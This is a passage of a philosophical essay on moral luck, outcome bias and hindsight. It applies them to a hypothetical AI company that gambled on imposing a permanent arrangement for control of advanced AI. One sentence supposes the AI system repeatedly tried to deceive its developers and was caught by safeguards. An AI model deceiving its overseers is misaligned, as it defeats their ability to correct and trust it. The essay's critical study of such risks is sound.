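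The encyclopedia also reports an example from Nathan Hanna. Jenny grew up in an isolated, idyllic society, where she never needed to develop the traits that help people resist tyranny. She would have collaborated if she had lived under a regime like the Nazis', but Hanna does not think she is as culpable as someone who actually collaborated. That seems right, and it suggests that Zimmerman's distinction works better for results than for the other things luck affects.

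### Results as evidence about the person

Another way to deny moral luck is to say that people treat results as evidence of what someone intended or how careful they were, which we seldom know exactly. A death on the road, for example, is some evidence of bad driving. Norvin Richards uses this idea to separate what people deserve from how others are entitled to treat them. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, compares Richards's distinction to the case of a jury that rightly acquits a guilty defendant because the evidence is too weak.

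Rosebury's own account starts from a duty to find things out. Besides having good intentions, people must look for relevant knowledge and allow for their own mistakes and biases, taking more care when more is at stake. A fair judge asks what someone knew when they chose and how hard they had tried to learn more. By this standard, Gauguin should have asked himself whether he had to leave home to become a great painter, whether his family would be happier if he stayed, and whether guilt would spoil his work. If he considered these questions as well as he could and chose honestly, failure would not show that he was morally unjustified, nor would success show that he was justified, since it would be "just gambler's luck".

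In the bath case, Rosebury thinks the parent is equally negligent whether or not the baby survives. He describes the case where the baby dies as negligence multiplied by disaster, and the other as negligence multiplied by nothing much. This suggests a better reading of Nagel's formula, in which the product measures how terrible the whole event was and the parent's fault is only one of the two factors.

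The same approach allows people to be glad of the results of wrong acts. Someone can be pleased that the Democrats won the American presidency in 1960, believe they would have lost without electoral irregularities, and still condemn whoever was responsible. People living under the lucky company's arrangement could likewise be glad of it and condemn those who brought it about. They could also ask whether the company's leaders had investigated as thoroughly as the stakes required and been suspicious enough of a conclusion that put them in charge.

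This argument is weaker when there is nothing left to find out. Suppose judges have every email and safety test from both companies, and can see that they were equally careful. The judges learn nothing new about the unlucky company's leaders from the disaster, but it still seems right for those leaders to feel much worse. Rosebury could reply that people form their habits of blame in a world where nobody has complete records, and experiments on blame give this kind of explanation some support. That reply may explain why the feeling persists, but not why it would seem shocking if the leaders didn't have it.

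### Feelings that differ when the blame does not

Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, tries to explain this. Two truck drivers have failed to have their brakes checked, which raises their risk of an accident by ten per cent. One kills a child. He has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and wants to do something for the family. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident the next morning, books a brake check and drives to work. Wolf thinks the two men deserve equal blame. But we would be appalled if the driver who killed the child reacted as calmly as the other, and we would worry about the driver who got home safely if he had the nightmares.

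Wolf explains this by describing a virtue that has no name, which is taking responsibility for what one causes beyond what one's fault strictly requires. For example, someone who breaks a vase may offer to pay for it even if it is unclear whether they were careless. A negligent driver who kills a child might correctly point out that thousands of other people are just as negligent, but it troubles Wolf that he treats the death as having little to do with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Judith Jarvis Thomson among the other philosophers who think that feelings may reasonably differ with the outcome but moral assessments should not.

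On Wolf's account, any survivors among the unlucky company's leaders should be devastated in a way that the lucky company's leaders need not be, although the two groups are equally blameworthy. Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, objects that if people who cause more harm ought to blame themselves more, there is no good reason to deny that they are more blameworthy. Wolf answers that no rule fixes how much guilt a given fault deserves, so the amount can reasonably depend on other things too. Another critic, Darren Domsky, says we not only want the unlucky driver to feel worse but also judge him to be worse. Wolf can reply that the driver's friends rightly try to console him by saying how small his fault was, though the child's parents might judge him less generously.

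Wolf leaves open whether this virtue also applies to good results. She thinks it is valuable partly because it is generous, since the person who pays for the vase gives up something for someone else's benefit, but leaders who claim credit for a success give up nothing. Her other reason is that it is healthy to accept our effects on the world as part of who we are, even when luck contributed to them. People can be moderately proud of winning an honour or mending a tap. That would allow the lucky company's leaders some pride in the good result, but by the same reasoning they would also have to accept having shut everyone else out as part of who they are.

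### Enoch and Marmor's case against moral luck

Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, argue that many apparent examples of moral luck come from confusing different judgments. Suppose Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk and run a red light, but only Brian kills a pedestrian. If we say that Brian did something worse, we may only mean that the whole event was worse, as one earthquake is worse than another if it kills more people, and not that Brian is more to blame.

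Brian did kill someone and Arnold didn't, but Enoch and Marmor point out that people are responsible for their actions only under some descriptions. If the pedestrian had been about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian would also have prevented the cure, yet few people would hold him morally responsible for millions of deaths. A defender of moral luck therefore needs a reason to blame Brian for a killing and not just for driving drunk. This effectively answers Nagel's remark that the result determines what someone has done. Both companies gambled with everyone's future without asking, and although "ruined the world" is a true description of what one of them did, that alone doesn't make it more blameworthy.

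Enoch and Marmor separate being blameworthy from reactions to blame, such as punishment, public condemnation and remorse. These reactions can have other justifications, such as discouraging the next offender. The same applies to praise. In their example, Debbie risks her life to save a drowning child, while Edward, who would have done the same, never meets anyone in danger. People have good reason to celebrate Debbie because her action can serve as an example, but she is not a better person than Edward. Celebrating the lucky company would hold up an unauthorised gamble as an example to other companies.

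Enoch and Marmor also consider gambles that are justified. An investor who makes a sound decision and loses her money is not to blame, but nobody has to reimburse her. In a starker case, a hundred people will die unless you pull the correct one of two handles, and you have no idea which it is. If you guess wrong, they think you still did what morality required and that it would be irrational to reproach yourself. They conclude that people who feel guilty after ordinary accidents may partly be wondering whether they could have been more careful.

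The unlucky company could not use the handles case as a defence, because in that case doing nothing guarantees disaster and there is no time to learn more. The company had an alternative no more dangerous than acting, and nobody required it to choose for everyone else.

Philosophers who follow P. F. Strawson raise a difficulty for Enoch and Marmor. They think being blameworthy just is being someone whom others can appropriately resent or react to in similar ways. If it is appropriate to resent Brian more than Arnold, then Brian is more blameworthy, and the distinction between blame and reactions to it fails. Enoch and Marmor reply that resentment is appropriate because a person is blameworthy, so it cannot be what makes them blameworthy. They add that Strawson's followers must themselves pick out some core reactions, since it can be wrong to punish someone who is to blame. But Enoch and Marmor's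 own example of a core reaction is resentment, which clearly increases with harm. They would have to say that survivors of the disaster who resented the unlucky company more than they would have resented the lucky one were partly expressing grief or were mistaken, which is possible but would be hard for the survivors to hear.

### The case that results do matter

Hartman defends moral luck by attacking the most popular compromise, the view that luck in circumstances and character can affect blame but luck in results cannot. Its supporters say it would be unfair to blame Killer more than Merely Reckless. Hartman asks why it is then fair to blame Merely Reckless more than Works Tonight, when the difference between those two is also due to luck.

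Hartman suggests that blaming someone fairly for an event requires only that it depended at least partly on their free choice and that they had a fair opportunity to avoid it. Killer meets both conditions, because she could have arranged another way home and could foresee that driving drunk might kill someone. Hartman thinks that luck in results is in one respect easier to accept than luck in circumstances, because people can avoid the moral risk of killing a pedestrian by not driving drunk, but they can't choose which temptations they will face. Similarly, the unlucky company's leaders chose to accept a one in five chance of ruining everyone's future, so they can hardly complain that it is unfair to blame them for doing so.

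Moore goes further and argues that causing harm really does make people more blameworthy. He thinks this best explains why people resent those who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and why they feel guiltier when they cause it themselves. He also doubts that these cases involve luck in the ordinary sense, which he takes to mean something freakish. A gunman whose bullet hits its target is not lucky just because no hurricane blew it off course. By that standard, the company that succeeded at 80% was not lucky, although the other company's failure was not very freakish either.

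Hartman's two conditions state what has to be true before someone can be blameworthy for a death, and Killer satisfies them. This doesn't show that Killer is more blameworthy, because Zimmerman could agree and still say that Killer is to blame for more things but not to a greater degree. In this paper, Hartman argues only that fairness gives no good reason to reject moral luck in results while accepting the other kinds.

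There may be a better reason for treating results differently. Crisp, in *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, argues that morality concerns what people decide to do in the circumstances they actually face. He compares a reckless driver with one who stops in time at a red light because she is naturally attentive and has had excellent training. Luck may have given her both advantages, but nobody would say that the two drove equally badly. Two reckless drivers who jump the same light do drive equally badly, even if a pedestrian is crossing in front of only one of them. Similarly, the lucky and unlucky companies both made a decision that a rival without the chance to act never made.

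Defenders of moral luck also have trouble explaining how results affect blame. Matthew Talbert makes this point with two cases from other philosophers. In both, two assassins shoot a victim, who dies. Either shot would have been enough in the first case, but both were necessary in the second. Whether the assassins contributed more to the death in one case than in the other depends on which theory of causation is correct. Talbert finds it hard to believe that someone who changed their mind about causation should also change their mind about how blameworthy the assassins are. He argues that if the size of a person's contribution to a death doesn't affect how much blame they deserve, the death itself doesn't either.

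### Less blame is still blame

Those who deny moral luck have the better case about blame. They have the most difficulty accounting for the survivors' resentment, but it is easier to believe that this anger exceeds what the leaders deserve than that two groups who made the same wrong decision for the same reasons deserve different amounts of blame. The lucky company is therefore no less blameworthy than the unlucky one.

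Even if Hartman and Moore are right, the lucky company avoids only the blame for causing a disaster, and still deserves blame for imposing the gamble. Suppose that imposing the gamble on everyone deserves 10 units of blame, and that causing the disaster deserves another 40. The unlucky company then deserves 50 units and the lucky company 10. To remove those 10, the lucky company's defenders would have to show that a good result can cancel blame for a wrong decision, and Hartman's conditions do not establish this.

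Less blame would not mean that the decision was justified. People blame a drunk driver less if he gets home without hitting anyone, but they don't conclude that he was right to drive. Nagel calls the parent whose baby survives merely careless, which is still a criticism. Showing that a decision was right takes more than showing that nobody was hurt, though people easily treat the two as the same, especially when they are relieved. Nagel offers a further argument only for cases like the successful revolution, and the company would first have to show that its gamble was such a case.

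Praise is even harder for the lucky company to earn. Nagel contrasts someone who rescues a person from a burning building with someone who drops the person from a twelfth-storey window while trying to. Success may well add to the praise a rescuer deserves, but the attempt was right either way. Hartman similarly advises people who want good moral luck to perform good actions that have foreseeable good consequences. Neither point shows that luck can make a wrong decision praiseworthy.

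Adam Smith, whom Crisp discusses, thought that praise and blame properly belong to people's intentions, but that responding to results has practical advantages. One is that people try harder when others reward success. But rewarding unauthorised gambles that succeed would encourage more companies to take them.

The lucky company's leaders may still deserve praise for particular things they did well. Perhaps they ran careful safety tests, gave up profits to make the system safer, or reported their doubts honestly. But the unlucky company's leaders did the same things and deserve the same praise. Anyone who admires the lucky leaders for their courage and vision should be willing to admire the unlucky ones for the same qualities, even though the same gamble ruined the world in their case.

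## What a good result shows about the decision, and how it misleads judges

Even if luck cannot change how much blame the company's leaders deserve, a success is some evidence, though weak, that they decided carefully. In experiments, people infer more from results than the results support.

### What one success is worth

Suppose an observer of the worked case doesn't know how good the company's evidence was. She thinks it equally likely that the true chance of success was 80%, as the company said, or only 50%. The true chance here means the figure a competent assessor with all the company's information would have given.

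Among 1,000 such gambles, half with an 80% chance of success and half with a 50% chance, we would expect 400 successes from the first group and 250 from the second. Of those 650 successes, 400 (62%) come from gambles with an 80% chance. Learning that the company succeeded should therefore raise the observer's confidence in its 80% figure from 50% to 62%.

That increase is too small to justify the decision. Acting alone was better than waiting only if its chance of success was above 72%. The observer's overall estimate was 65% before the result, halfway between the two possibilities. It is now about 68%, so she should still think the company ought to have waited. Three independent successes would change her mind, by raising her confidence in the company's figure to 80% and her overall estimate to about 74%, but the company can permanently settle who controls advanced AI only once.

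She would have learned more from a failure, because failure is 2.5 times as likely at the worse odds, while success is only 1.6 times as likely at the better ones. A failure would have cut her confidence in the company's figure from 50% to 29%.

Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that a result can help a judge guess what the decider knew, but is irrelevant once the judge has all the same information. The company's files would be much better evidence than its success, but people may not ask to see them. As Baron and Hershey point out, people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

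### Ratings that follow the result

Outcome bias means rating a decision better or worse because of its result, even though the decider had the same information either way. Baron and Hershey tested for it by telling people the odds and varying only the outcome.

In one experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. In one case, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, they rated the decision that succeeded higher 44% of the time and the one that failed higher 9% of the time. The experimenters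 asked eight of the students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still depended on the results.

Some students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the story said. The third experiment made that harder to believe by using bets decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one of them, a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result alone moved the choice from mildly good to mildly bad, at the same odds of success that the company claimed. Even when the man took the $200 instead, participants rated him higher if they learned that the bet would have lost.

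Another experiment tested whom people would trust with the next decision. Each student in a class of 111 imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for the two of them, and that each red card won them $20 apiece. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix was unknown. In two of the four versions, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then from the ordinary one. When both cards won, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When both lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

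Yet the losing classmate had decided better, because a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to leave it and a red card is a reason to stay. The students preferred the classmate who had switched for no good reason and won. People impressed by the company's success might likewise be too willing to let its leaders make the next decision for everyone.

These were small experiments, mostly on students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, who each read only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Psychologists often report such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's d was 1.10 when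 the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

Most participants in the replication thought that results should count, whereas most students in 1988 did not. Only 44 people said that results probably or definitely should not count, and their ratings also varied with the results (d = 0.64). Most people, then, would not have corrected their ratings on reflection. They may have understood a "good decision" as one that works out. But that meaning would not help the company, which needs to show that it judged well, and a patient's death is no evidence of whether it was wise to accept an 8% risk that everybody already knew about.

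People also seem to mind someone deciding for another person mainly when it ends badly. After a success, participants rated the physician's decision in one version of the case and the patient's in the other almost equally, at 1.81 and 1.76. After a failure, they rated the physician's at 0.45 and the patient's at 0.90. When they explained their ratings, 29 of the 175 who read about the physician's failure raised ethical concerns, compared with 16 of the 177 who read about the physician's success. Participants weren't told whether the patient agreed to the operation, so this is only a hint about acting without a mandate. If the pattern holds more widely, a good result would make the company's judgment look better and make people less likely to ask who gave it permission.

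Neither the original experiment nor the replication included a group that heard no result, so we can't tell how much of the gap between success and failure comes from success improving people's opinion and how much from failure lowering it.

### Judging one case alone

Knowing a result can also change how likely people think it was all along, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal, and asked how probable each of several endings had been. People who had been told that a particular ending occurred rated it more probable than people who had not been told. They did so even when he asked them to answer as people who did not know the ending would.

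Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures, one from 2025. But other researchers have found the general effect with other materials, so it does not depend on that one experiment.

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, connect hindsight to blame. In their main story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version she comes back to find him drowned, and in the other he is standing where she left him. Among 196 people who each read only one version, those who read that the boy drowned blamed the mother more (d = 0.39) and thought she deserved considerably more punishment (d = 0.79).

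A further experiment with 566 people was designed to find the reason. Those who read about Anna put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read about Beth. Anna's readers did not think she had known more about the danger than Beth's readers thought Beth had, but they agreed more strongly that she *should* have known it was high. In another story, about a toymaker who uses a new supplier's paint without testing it for lead, differences in perceived risk and negligence statistically accounted for the whole effect of the result on blame.

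The effect nearly disappeared when people could compare the two mothers. Of 95 participants who read both stories, 87% gave Anna and Beth exactly the same blame. The averages still differed slightly (d = 0.24) because of the remaining minority. Fewer participants, 64%, gave them the same punishment. Kneer and Machery conclude that most people don't hold the intuition said to create the problem of moral luck, and that the extra blame when a case is judged alone is an error due to hindsight. *They should have known better* reports similar results for a driver in an accident. In its second study, with 341 participants, the outcome had a fairly small effect on blame, mostly through judgments of negligence, but a substantial effect on punishment.

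The evidence that this is an error is weaker than it looks. In the worked case, an observer who learns of a success should put the original chance of success at 68%, and one who learns of a failure should put it at 59%. They can therefore reasonably disagree by about ten points, which is close to the gap between the groups who read about Anna and Beth. The side-by-side comparison doesn't show whether the gap is an error either, because a rational judge who knew that the two situations were identical would also give them the same risk. The roulette bets are better evidence of error, since nobody could learn anything about the odds from the result. It is also unclear whether participants blamed Anna because they thought she was negligent. They rated negligence after hearing the ending, so some may have called her negligent because they already blamed her.

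Whether the effect reflects inference, error or both, people living under the company's arrangement would be like those who read only about Beth. They would see one company succeed and could only imagine the same gamble failing. They would probably conclude that disaster had never been very likely and that the leaders had therefore not been reckless. Kneer and Machery's experiments compared harm with no harm, however, whereas the company's success is a large benefit. Gratitude for that benefit might make judges even more lenient, but the experiments did not test this.

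### Remedies for hindsight

*Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023) reports ten experiments with 2,043 people on how to reduce the effect of outcomes on judgment. In one of the two stories used, a farmer houses her fruit pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She usually pays for flood protection, but this year she spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. The table shows how much people's judgments differed between the two endings, in Cohen's d, under each condition.

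| What participants did | Gap in blame | Gap in punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the odds before reading the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read both possible endings, then learned which happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's statement that the chance of a flood was 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Across both stories, estimating the odds beforehand did not significantly reduce the effect of the result on blame or negligence. People who had made their own forecast still revised it once they knew the ending. Considering the other ending worked better, and in the second story, about a man speeding through an intersection, it eliminated the difference in blame.

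The expert's figure also worked well, making judgments of risk and negligence roughly equal for the two endings. But some difference in blame remained, and more than half of participants still put the chance of a flood above the expert's 5%.

For the worked case, the most practical remedy is to make judges picture in detail the unlucky company and the world it ruined before they give a verdict. They would then have to say what that company's leaders did wrong and whether the lucky company's leaders had done anything different.

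Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose expert witnesses carefully because their figures have so much influence. In the worked case, the only estimate comes from the company itself, and the people best able to check it may work for the company or live under its control. A confident statement that the risk had been 20% would lead everyone to judge the decision by a number that might be wrong. Unless the company acts in secret, an independent panel could examine the evidence and publish its opinion of the decision before anyone knows the result. That opinion would stay on record even if the panel's members later changed their minds.

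### When only survivors can judge

So far, the observer could have seen either result. But if the disaster would have killed everyone, anyone alive to judge the company will see a success, whether the chance of success was 80%, 50% or 1%.

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a similar problem with natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Scientists often estimate how frequent these are from the record of past events. But people can only observe a history that allowed them to exist, so the record leaves out the catastrophes that would have prevented this. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening in the past, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. In 100 such histories, 50 have no catastrophe, and five have one that people survive. Survivors would therefore find a catastrophe in only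 five of 55 histories, or 9%, although the original chance was 50%. If the catastrophe always killed everyone, survivors would never find one. The three conclude that a clean record gives no basis for confidence about such events.

In the worked case, this reasoning suggests that the observer should stay at 50%. Any living judge was bound to see a success whether the company's chance was 80% or 50%, so seeing one cannot favour either possibility over the other.

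Critics reply that the observer's survival was not certain under either figure. The day before the gamble, she put her chance of surviving at 65%. Survival was more likely if the company's figure was right, so being alive afterwards is evidence for it. If 1,000 such gambles were split evenly between an 80% and a 50% chance of survival, 400 of the first group and 250 of the second would leave survivors. If all the survivors said that the company's figure was right, 62% of them would be correct, the same share as when failure left people alive. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues more generally that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias risk estimates in the way the 2010 paper claims.

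The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad illustrates the critics' answer. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. It would be much more sensible for the prisoner to suspect that they missed on purpose than to say that there is nothing to explain because he would not be wondering about it if they had hit him. Elliott Sober argued in 2004 that a bystander may conclude that they missed on purpose but the prisoner may not, because the prisoner could not have observed any other outcome. Oddly, this implies that if the two of them started with the same beliefs and talked afterwards, they would know all the same facts and still have to disagree about the marksmen.

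Whether an observer should move from 50% depends on whether that starting point already takes her survival into account. Someone who was alive before the gamble and thought 50% then should move to 62%. A historian born a century later had no opinion before the gamble. If she studies the company's methods, knowing that humanity survived, and then decides that the two figures are equally likely, she has already counted the success and should stay at 50%. But if she asks how plausible the two figures would have seemed to someone on the day, and answers 50%, she has not yet counted it and should also move to 62%.

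I think the critics are right about the observer in the worked case, and *Anthropic Shadow* is right about a cruder way of reasoning. Suppose humanity survived three independent gambles of this kind, each of which could have killed everyone. A judge who just counted results might conclude that such gambles are safe, but survivors would see three successes and no failures whatever the odds had been. The observer who began with two possible figures would be 80% confident in the better one, but she would still think the next gamble had about a 26% chance of killing everyone.

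In the worked case, the dispute makes little practical difference. An observer who stays at 50% puts the company's chance of success at 65%, and one who moves to 62% puts it at about 68%, both below the 72% the company needed. Either observer would learn more from evidence that people could have collected whatever the odds were, such as the company's safety tests and records of smaller failures. Similarly, physicists are confident about the Trinity test because they understand the nuclear reactions involved. Everyone's survival alone would give them far less reason for confidence.

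## Comparing the result with outcomes nobody can observe

Even an observer who knew the exact odds of the company's gamble would not know how waiting would have turned out. She needs some idea of that, because a result worth 100 does not vindicate the gamble if waiting would have produced one worth 120. People usually learn about an alternative by finding something similar to compare. Doctors give some patients in a trial a placebo, and voters who dislike a tax can look at a country without it, or repeal it and see what happens. When a permanent arrangement covers everyone, there is no other country to look at and no chance to try the alternative later. People can only estimate how waiting would have gone, and the estimate depends on what might have made waiting fail.

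### How much better than waiting?

By the company's figures, waiting was worth 72 on average. If the company's success is not evidence of how waiting would have gone, it does not change that average, and the actual result is 28 points better. There is also a 20% chance that waiting would have led to an excellent agreement, which would have been better than the actual result.

The advantage was only eight points on the day of the choice. It has grown because the company no longer counts the risk that its own plan would cause a disaster, but still counts the risk that waiting would have led to one. That is fair if the two disasters had separate causes, for example if the company's plan could fail only through a design flaw and waiting could fail only if the negotiations collapsed into war.

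But both disasters might have the same cause. Suppose every route to advanced AI ends in disaster if AI is hard to align, and none does if it is easy. Since the company succeeded, AI must have been easy to align, so waiting would not have ended in disaster either. The only possible results of waiting are then the two kinds of agreement, and the decent one, worth 80, is three times as likely as the excellent one, worth 120. Waiting would therefore have averaged 90, which reduces the company's advantage to 10. The chance that waiting would have done better rises to 25%.

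The table shows how waiting would have gone in the 80 successes we would expect from 100 such gambles.

| If the company had waited | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 16 | 0 |
| Decent agreement | 48 | 60 |
| Excellent agreement | 16 | 20 |
| Average value of waiting | 72 | 90 |
| Advantage of the company's result | 28 | 10 |

A success can therefore be evidence that the gamble was unnecessary. Suppose a man thinks his neighbour's house is full of gas, so he breaks down her door and strikes a match to look for her. If nothing explodes, there was probably no gas and no need to break the door. Similarly, if the disasters share a cause, the company cannot claim to have rescued people from the danger of waiting, because its success shows that there was no such danger.

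The same assumption gives the company whose gamble failed an excuse, because its leaders could truthfully say that waiting would have ruined the world too. If the causes were separate, they would not have this excuse, since waiting would have been worth 72 on average.

Which assumption is right depends on why the plan worked. In the earlier invented example, AI had a 75% chance of being easy to align, and if it was hard, the founder's design still had a 20% chance of working. We can also assume that waiting is safe if AI is easy to align and has an 80% chance of disaster if it is hard, whether or not the founder's design would have worked. The overall risk of waiting is still 20%. The company's success was then 10 points better than waiting if AI was easy to align, and 82 points better if it was hard, because waiting would have averaged only 18.

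Fifteen of every sixteen successes come from an easy AI, so the average gain is 14.5 points. But engineers could later examine the system and the training records. If they found that it had repeatedly tried to deceive its developers, and that the founder's safeguards had caught it each time, the company would have a much better claim to have averted something.

### Choosing the baseline

Keeping the old world was not an option in the worked case. A negotiated agreement would also have brought advanced AI, along with most of the cures and wealth that people now credit to the company. But the company's supporters would probably compare life under the arrangement with life before it. By that comparison, the result is 70 points better if the old world, continued indefinitely, was worth 30.

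The most likely alternative was a decent agreement, which would make the gain 20 points. This is easier to picture than an average, but it ignores the 40% chance that waiting would have led to a different outcome. The averages of 72 and 90 include every possibility, so they are better measures of what the choice was worth, although waiting could never have produced exactly 72 or 90.

The company fell 20 points short of the best available result. That comparison is a little unfair, because the company could choose to wait but could not choose an excellent agreement. It is better to compare its choice with the best option it had, including any that the table omits. Suppose another year of safety work would have cut the risk of acting alone to 10%, with no other downside. Acting a year later would then have averaged 90, and the company's choice would have been 10 points worse than its best option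 at the time, even though it beat waiting for an agreement.

The best possible future may also be much better than anything in the table. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, but that the future will then probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He thinks a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall radically short of that. If we take the figures as exactly 80% and 10%, removing every risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making the future as good as possible if we survive would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

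If the company's 100 is only a tenth of what was feasible, the best future is worth 1,000. On the day, waiting was then as good as acting if it had a 0.9% chance of leading to that future instead of to a decent agreement. A 1.1% chance would cancel the ten-point advantage that acting still has after a success when the disasters share a cause.

Anyone can win an argument of this kind by choosing a large enough number, and the 10% is MacAskill's judgment, not a measurement. He and Fin Moorhouse also argue that people are unlikely to reach the best futures even if they avoid catastrophe. If so, waiting would probably not have led to them either.

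The argument is stronger as an objection to making the result permanent. MacAskill says we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and that committing now to one vision would be a great mistake. He prefers to aim for "viatopia", a condition in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. The objection would apply less to an arrangement that settled who controls AI but left people free to change nearly everything else, and more to one that also fixed how they live.

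MacAskill adds, crediting Philip Trammell, that a world that needed saving is probably worse than one that did not, because it is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly run. This makes it harder for the company to claim both that it saved the world and that an excellent future lies ahead. If other governments and companies were about to cause a catastrophe, they and their successors will still be part of the world the company has to run.

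### When someone worse might have acted

Developers often lower the baseline by saying that somebody else would have built the technology anyway. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Elon Musk's explanation in June 2025 of why he had entered the AI race after years of warnings. He said he had been dragging his feet until he realised that it was happening with or without him, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant". An engineer at OpenAI can likewise reason that the company would carry on without her, and that Google would continue if OpenAI closed.

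In the worked case, suppose a rival might have imposed an arrangement worth 40. The company can claim a gain of 60 points, its 100 minus that 40, only if the rival was able to act, willing to, ready before negotiators could finish, and likely to do worse. If each of these is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. Waiting would then have averaged about 59, so the gain is about 41 points. Even this may count the rival twice, because the table's 20% chance of disaster from waiting could already include the risk of a reckless competitor.

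To support the claim, the company would need evidence about a particular rival, such as its stock of computer chips, its internal plans and how it behaved when it had smaller chances to act alone. The scientists who began the Manhattan Project did have a particular rival in mind, because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Their fear was reasonable at the time, but it was mistaken. In late 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the German programme was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else carried on.

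*Making Sense of the Death Race* proposes a test of sincerity for AI researchers who justify the risk they are taking by saying that China will otherwise do it first. The essay argues that they did not give this reason when OpenAI began, and that anyone who thought both winning and losing the race would be terrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. This is a fair test of motives, but it cannot show whether China would do it first, because people can also use a true claim as an excuse.

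This is partly true. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another developer might overtake them in a couple of years. A single company that quietly gave up would gain even less time.

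But Scher and colleagues describe worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem, in which any one of them can do little by stopping alone, though they could do a great deal together. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban very large training runs, track AI chips and inspect how people use them. They admit that the political will does not exist yet. The right baseline for a company deciding whether to give up and say nothing may be a race that continues without that company, but this baseline is too low for one with enough influence to help bring about an agreement.

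Believing the claim also helps make it true. Imagine five companies that each have a 30% chance of acting alone. Each can correctly say there is a 76% chance that at least one of the other four will act. But perhaps each is that likely to act only because it expects the others to. If an agreement with inspections cut each company's chance to 5%, the 76% would fall to 19%. Without the agreement, all five would be right about their rivals while helping to create the danger they describe. When Musk joined the race, he gave every other developer one more rival to worry about.

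Rivals can also make the same claim about the company. If each of two companies says the other would be worse, at least one is wrong.

### Luck and control in October 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was secretly preparing nuclear missiles. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On 28 October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed (Katzenstein, *The Missiles of 1962*, 2025). In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

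According to George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, most of Kennedy's advisers first wanted to bomb the missile sites, as did Kennedy himself for two days. In 1969 Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, still thought an air strike had been the only effective method, and in an article in *Esquire* he attributed Kennedy's success to "plain dumb luck".

Acheson claimed both that Kennedy had been lucky and that a strike would have been better. Later evidence supports only the first claim. The National Security Archive reports that the Soviets had also brought dozens of nuclear-tipped cruise missiles to Cuba, and had moved some close to the American base at Guantánamo Bay in case of an invasion. The History News Network adds that Soviet troops had ambiguous instructions about when to use such weapons, and that American commanders had no intelligence that the weapons were there. A strike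 might therefore have started a nuclear war for a reason Acheson knew nothing about.

This shows that people can sometimes learn about an option nobody took. The weapons were in Cuba whichever option Kennedy chose, so finding out about them improves our estimate of what a strike would have done. In the worked case, evidence about how hard the AI was to align, or what a rival was planning on the day, could improve our estimate of what the option not taken would have led to.

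How impressive Kennedy's success looks depends on what the blockade is compared with. It was probably much safer than an air strike, but it looks more dangerous than leaving the missiles where they were. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, briefly suggested leaving them, on the ground that "a missile is a missile". He soon changed his mind, and Kennedy worried more about the political effects than the military ones. Kennedy could also have approached Khrushchev privately, but he thought that words alone would achieve nothing and might make the Soviets rush to finish the sites. He may have been right, but he eventually traded the Turkish missiles in private, so an earlier offer might have worked.

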